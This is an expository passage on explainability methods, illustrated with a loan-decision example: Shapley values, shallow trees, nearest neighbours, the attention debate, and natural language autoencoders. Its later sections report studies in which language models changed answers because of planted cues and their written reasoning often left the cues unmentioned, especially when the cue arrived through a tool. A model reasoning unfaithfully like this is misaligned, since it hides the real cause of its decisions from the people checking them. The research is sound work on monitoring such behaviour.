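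## Methods that fit no single family

A lender that decides by a linear formula knows the form of its model completely, so an explanation of one decision can tell people much more about the others. In a linear regression, as *Methods Overview* points out, a feature's Shapley value is simply its centred effect, which is the coefficient times the gap between the applicant's value and the average:

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

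Under the additive loan formula, 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.2B + 0.1C, the refused applicant's centred effects are +0.2 for a steady income, −0.1 for high debt and +0.05 for a long history. Adding these to the average score of 0.45 gives the applicant's score of 0.6.

In the original loan model, the effect of learning the income depended on whether we already knew the debt. In the additive formula, learning the value of feature j changes the expected score by βⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) whatever else we know, so the order in which we learn the features doesn't matter.

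This arithmetic belongs to two families when classified by whether a method changes the deciding model, when it acts and which inputs its explanation must cover. Adopting the formula replaces the model, and the formula's coefficients hold for every applicant. Shapley values are computed afterwards and explain one applicant's result. The two accounts can't conflict here. Someone who knows that the model is linear and that half of all applicants have low debt can divide the Shapley value, −0.1, by the applicant's difference from the average, −0.5, and recover the coefficient, 0.2.

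The match depends on how the program fills in unknown features. Suppose low debt and a long history always go together, and the program fills in one to fit the other. For someone with high debt and a short history, whichever fact we learn first implies the second and lowers the expected score by 0.15. Each fact then gets −0.075, although the centred effects are −0.1 and −0.05. In logistic regression, the match holds for the log odds but not for probabilities. A coefficient of 0.7 doubles the odds, which takes one borrower from 50% to 67% and another from 90% to 95%. *Methods Overview* classifies calculating these changes in probability as a post hoc step, so even a standard interpretable model needs some explaining after training.

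### Boosted trees with one question each

Boosted trees are hard to read partly because a single tree can combine several features. An engineer can limit the depth, which is the number of successive tests in a tree. At depth 1, each tree uses one feature, as in an explainable boosting machine, so the trees add up to a generalized additive model with one curve per feature. At depth 2, a tree can test income and then debt, so it can learn that low debt helps only people with a steady income. With enough trees, depth 1 reproduces the additive loan formula, which approves the refused applicant, and depth 2 reproduces the original formula, which refuses the applicant.

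Lowering the depth of the trees is therefore a replacement, even though the names of the program and the kind of model don't change. Sorting the finished trees into curves is a post hoc step that leaves every score unchanged. *Methods Overview* mentions a variant by Yang and colleagues (2024) that sorts shallow trees into single-feature effects and interactions, then prunes some of them, which can change the scores. A lender that makes decisions with the pruned version has replaced its model, but if it keeps using the full version and shows applicants the pruned one, the pruned version is a surrogate.

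### Models that people can read one prediction at a time

A nearest-neighbour model has no formula for the applicant to read. Suppose the lender has records of 100 past borrowers for each of the eight combinations. The model scores an applicant by the repayment rate among the 400 borrowers whose records differ from the applicant's in at most one feature. For the refused applicant, 210 of those 400 repaid, so the score is 0.525. This model makes the same decision as the original one for all eight combinations.

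If a lender scores applicants by the share of similar borrowers who repaid, then "Of the 400 borrowers most like you, 210 repaid" explains a score completely. But it doesn't tell the applicant what paying off their debt would do, because they would then be compared with different borrowers. Of those 400, 250 repaid, so the score would rise to 0.625 and the applicant would get the loan. The lender has replaced its model, which is the first of the three approaches, but each explanation covers only one applicant. The three-way division assumes that people can follow a replacement model for all inputs, which is too strong an assumption for this method.

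With real data, the list of neighbours can also be too long to read. Miftachov and colleagues found that, with settings chosen for accuracy, an average of 12% to 29% of the training records effectively shared the weight in each prediction, depending on the version. In a dataset of a few thousand people, that is hundreds of neighbours. Using only five reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 81.3%.

Those neighbours came from a network that had learned what to count as similar. On a diabetes dataset, five neighbours chosen this way gave 75.3% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for five chosen by plain distance. The learned neighbours resembled the patient more closely in blood glucose and less closely in skin thickness. This pattern is medically sensible, but it isn't visible in the weighted average, so a reader needs further analysis to find it.

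Prototype networks also combine readable and opaque parts, with a readable sum on top of opaque layers that measure similarity to examples. They belong partly to all three families because they replace an ordinary network, are trained to be explainable, and give results that users read one photograph at a time. A concept bottleneck combines them in much the same way but uses named concepts instead of examples.

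### The dispute over attention

Attention weights look like the weights on a list of neighbours. For word i, the weight is

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where q is a list of d numbers computed at the current position, kᵢ is a similar list for word i, and the sum covers all the words. Miftachov and colleagues note that this is a standard form of weighted averaging. Their model averages recorded outcomes, though, which anyone can read. Attention averages lists of numbers in which earlier layers may already have mixed information from several words, so a large weight on "debt" need not mean that the word "debt" mattered.

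Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in recurrent networks that classified texts, answered questions and compared sentences. They had two main arguments:

- If the weights show which words matter, they should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the effect of deleting a word. The correlations were generally weak.
- If the weights explain the output, very different weights should produce a different output. Shuffling them often changed the output little, and for many texts the researchers could construct quite different weights that left it almost unchanged.

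The second result could arise when two words have the same list of numbers, because giving them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then produces the same average as giving them 0.1 and 0.9.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*:

- A network computes its weights from the text, and training fits them together with everything else. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, which gave them far more freedom than any trained network has. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to match the original predictions with different attention. This was possible to some extent, but how well it worked varied between datasets.
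- On some datasets, fixing all the weights to be equal barely reduced accuracy. Attention isn't needed there, so those datasets can't show whether it explains anything.
- Weights also differ between training runs that start from different random numbers, and a constructed alternative should be judged against that ordinary variation.
- When they gave the original network's weights to a simpler model that read each word without context, it did better than with equal weights or with weights from the networks trained to differ. So the original weights held useful information about the words.
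- The existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

The last point holds for separately trained networks, as it did for equally accurate loan rules. But Jain and Wallace's test shuffles the attention weights in the network that made the prediction. If this hardly changes the output, the weights are poor evidence that a particular word determined the prediction. Neither paper settles how to interpret attention in a large language model, which has many more layers.

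Engineers include attention mainly to improve predictions, so its presence doesn't make a network interpretable by design. Reading the attention weights is easier to classify. It is a local explanation, and it needs to be checked on the text in question. Training the weights to favor words that people highlighted is steering.

### Explanations that language models write

A lender could also ask a language model to decide on a loan and explain its decision. The explanation covers one applicant, and the model writes it itself. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so that text may be part of the computation. In either case, the explanation may not give the real reason for the decision.

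Researchers usually test this by planting a cue, as Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did with 12 open-weight models:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to that answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

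In 2025 Chen and colleagues found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young later found 69.7% overall, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the overall rate to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test, which Young attributes to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated model, so the higher rates don't show that models became more candid within a year.

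Models acknowledged 79.4% of cues that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of cues saying that the model had given this answer before. A rougher keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers, so a customer who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave models a cue that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the cue came through a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in the user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. A lender's model would probably fetch an applicant's file through a tool, the case in which models recorded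 such decisions less often.

### Whether training makes them more faithful

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a local explanation method to produce training examples. They masked each word of a text in turn, found the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, and trained the model to name that word. In other versions, the model learned to mask the word or to change it so that the answer would flip. An explanation counted as faithful if making the change it implied flipped the answer.

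Faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across two models, three tasks and three styles of explanation, but it stayed low. When the smaller model named the word behind its judgement of a text's sentiment, the rate rose from 12% to 30%. But even the training examples passed the test only 34% of the time, because removing one word often isn't enough to flip an answer. A true explanation can fail the test for the same reason. If an applicant with neither a steady income nor low debt is refused, "high debt" would count as unfaithful, although it is a sufficient reason for the refusal.

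Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to predict how their answers would change without a cue. The correct predictions came from the model's behaviour before this training, and they never updated them. The objective was

(error on the explanations) + λ × (change in the model's ordinary answers)

The answers still drifted, but the penalty limited how far. On multiple-choice questions with hints, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour 88% of the time and its old behaviour 78.5% of the time, although it had learned only from the old behaviour. Before training, the model's explanations matched its behaviour 14% to 18% of the time across the study's three tasks.

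Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. The effect also disappeared when too many of the training explanations disagreed with the model's current behaviour. In the successful case, changes to the model's internal activity that altered its answers tended to alter its explanations too, with a correlation of 0.89. This is decent evidence that the explanations and answers share some computation. However, each model was trained and tested on a single kind of cue, and it learned to predict the effect of removing that cue, not to describe how it reached its answer.

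Training of this kind is steering because it changes the model that makes the decisions. It produces a counterfactual explanation of one decision, which a lender can check by removing the cue and running the model again. The three families classify both parts correctly, but they don't distinguish explanations by who or what writes them. That distinction matters here because further training can change the decisions and the explanations together.

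### Putting internal activity into words

A natural language autoencoder describes a language model's activation, the list of numbers at one token and one layer, in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two adapted copies of the model being studied. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

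‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. Nothing in this objective requires z to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished versions recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another test, the description of a half-finished couplet mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about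 half the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. For example, a reconstructor could perfectly recover a loan applicant's three features from the note "steady income, high debt, long credit history; refused for renting a flat", even though the reason given for the refusal is false. Replacing it with the true reason would not improve the reconstruction.

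Other experiments support the objection. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes autoencoders that started from implausible summaries. They reconstructed activations nearly as well as the usual kind, but 99.3% of their statements were implausible. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, in three open models, invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

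Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the invented details and advise reading for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where people most want the tool, such as when they suspect a model of hiding its aims and have no independent record of them. They propose separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. Researchers would then edit the second part, as with the rabbit, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

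Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's native language, or the period of a book, from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Rewarding true claims for a short time at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate. In the test that came closest to examining why the model answered as it did, a judge had to tell from the description whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. But scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and the better design didn't raise them. This may be because the activations hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

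An autoencoder is a local, post hoc method by the three questions, because it leaves the deciding model unchanged, works after training and describes one activation at a time. But it explains an internal state instead of a decision, so there may be no output to compare it with, in which case fidelity is undefined. Transcoder replacement models, and weight-sparse models with bridges to dense ones, also describe internal steps, but they can be run to check whether they give the same output as the model being explained.

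### Classes or roles

The three families are better understood as uses of a method than as kinds of method, because the same method can fit more than one. A lender can use the additive loan formula to make decisions, to imitate the model that makes them, or to get the Shapley values for one applicant. A method that finds the most influential word can explain one answer or produce examples for training a model to explain its own answers. The mathematics is the same in each use, but the lender needs different evidence for each.

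Some methods can't fill every role. An influence function can trace a loan refusal to past borrowers, but it can't decide whether to grant a loan. A training penalty explains nothing until someone reads the model it produced. Some methods, such as prototype networks, fill several roles at once, and each role needs its own evidence.

For the cases involving language models, a fourth question is what explanations were rewarded for in training. This may be accurate reconstruction, agreement with people or correct predictions about the model's behaviour. Only the last directly rewards an explanation for being right about a decision. If a language model writes the refused applicant's letter and gives high debt as the reason, the lender can test this by changing the debt in the file, rerunning the model that made the decision and seeing whether the outcome changes.
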